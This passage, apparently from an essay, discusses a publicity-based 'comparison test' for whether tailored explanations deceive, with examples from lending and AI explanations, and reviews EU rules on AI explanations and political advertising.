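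The philosophical idea goes back at least to Kant, who wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if making the principle behind it public would defeat that principle's purpose. One of his examples is a ruler who makes promises to other states but reserves the right to break them whenever it suits him. If he announced this, nobody would deal with him. John Rawls adopted a related condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose principles for their society on the understanding that everyone will know them. Kant and Rawls were writing about principles, but messages are easier to collect, so the comparison test is easier to apply.

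For example, the lender sends experts the formula for compound interest and novices the snowball analogy. A novice who saw both might feel patronized but would have no reason to think the analogy had misled her, and an expert would learn nothing new. The versions therefore pass the comparison easily, even though their wording differs a lot.

Yang, Kagawa and Baba's adjusted explanations would fail if users compared them. The user in the earlier example read that education accounted for 22.5% of the AI's prediction. With the same adjustment, a user who relied 90% on education would read that it accounted for 82.5%. Each explanation looks plausible alone, but they can't both be true.

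Versions can also fail the test without contradicting each other. In Titova's model, a right voter who also read the message to left voters would know that the challenger's policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2. That range averages −0.1, so she would no longer vote for him. Anyone comparing versions should therefore check whether they conflict and whether another version contains something that would change a listener's mind.

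Feeling deceived is an unreliable sign of having been deceived, because people may resent a harmless difference in tone or miss a serious omission. Comparing versions can also do harm. A patient who asked not to hear about risks would learn about them if she read the version written for someone else. It would often be better for an auditor to compare versions, using invented applicants who differ in only one respect, such as how often they complain. This would also avoid showing Mara other people's financial details.

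The test works badly when there is only one version. If the lender puts the right to a review on page three of every letter, it passes because there is nothing to compare, yet every applicant will find it harder to correct a mistake. A lender that tells all its customers to multiply the monthly rate by 12 also passes, even though it misleads them.

One repair is to compare the letter with a version the lender could have sent, such as the common record. Another is to apply Kant's test by asking the lender to publish its reason for choosing the wording. If every letter began, "We put your right to a review on page three so that you won't use it", people would turn straight to page three. The policy works only while the reason stays private, so it fails the test. But Kant warned that passing the test doesn't make a principle just, because someone with enough power doesn't need to hide it. If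 Mara had nowhere else to borrow and the lender ignored every request for a review, the lender could announce its policy and lose nothing.

### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The amended text counts systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk but excludes those that detect financial fraud, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Mara might be able to use Article 86 if an AI system had assessed her credit, but perhaps not if fraud software had flagged her application.

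It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules on high-risk systems, including the rule that classifies them, were postponed and will apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then.

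Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Consumer credit law now entitles Mara to an explanation of an automated credit assessment, so Article 86 may add little for her. Article 86 doesn't require the lender to tell her that it tailored the explanation, or to give similar explanations to similar applicants. A lender could even cite the requirement for clarity as a reason to tailor its explanations.

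The European Union's 2024 regulation on political advertising comes closer to the comparison test. Each paid political advertisement must carry a label that identifies its sponsor and the campaign it belongs to, and states whether the sponsor targeted it. A longer notice gives details such as the amount spent and the source of the money. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that if the sponsor used personal data for targeting, recipients must also learn the logic and main criteria used to select them. The regulation provides for a public repository of online political advertisements, where a journalist could read a party's messages to different groups side by side.

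The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A pilot version of the repository opened for voluntary use on 12 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

By then there was less to compare, because Meta had stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), it blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Google also left the market, according to *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising. The group argues that the law should have dealt with transparency and checks on advertisers and left targeting alone. The platforms would then probably have stayed, and researchers could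 still have seen their advertisements.

Some political advertisements still appear without being labelled as political. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that 14 candidates from Fidesz, then Hungary's ruling party, placed 181 political advertisements on Facebook in January 2026, of which Meta identified and removed only 19. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported a similar problem in September. The European Commission scheduled a meeting with stakeholders for 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the regulation, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

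The regulation doesn't cover unpaid posts, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that it doesn't govern AI chatbots either. Under the AI Act, systems meant to influence how people vote are high-risk, but the rules for high-risk systems also start in December 2027. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are talking to an AI, a disclosure that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.
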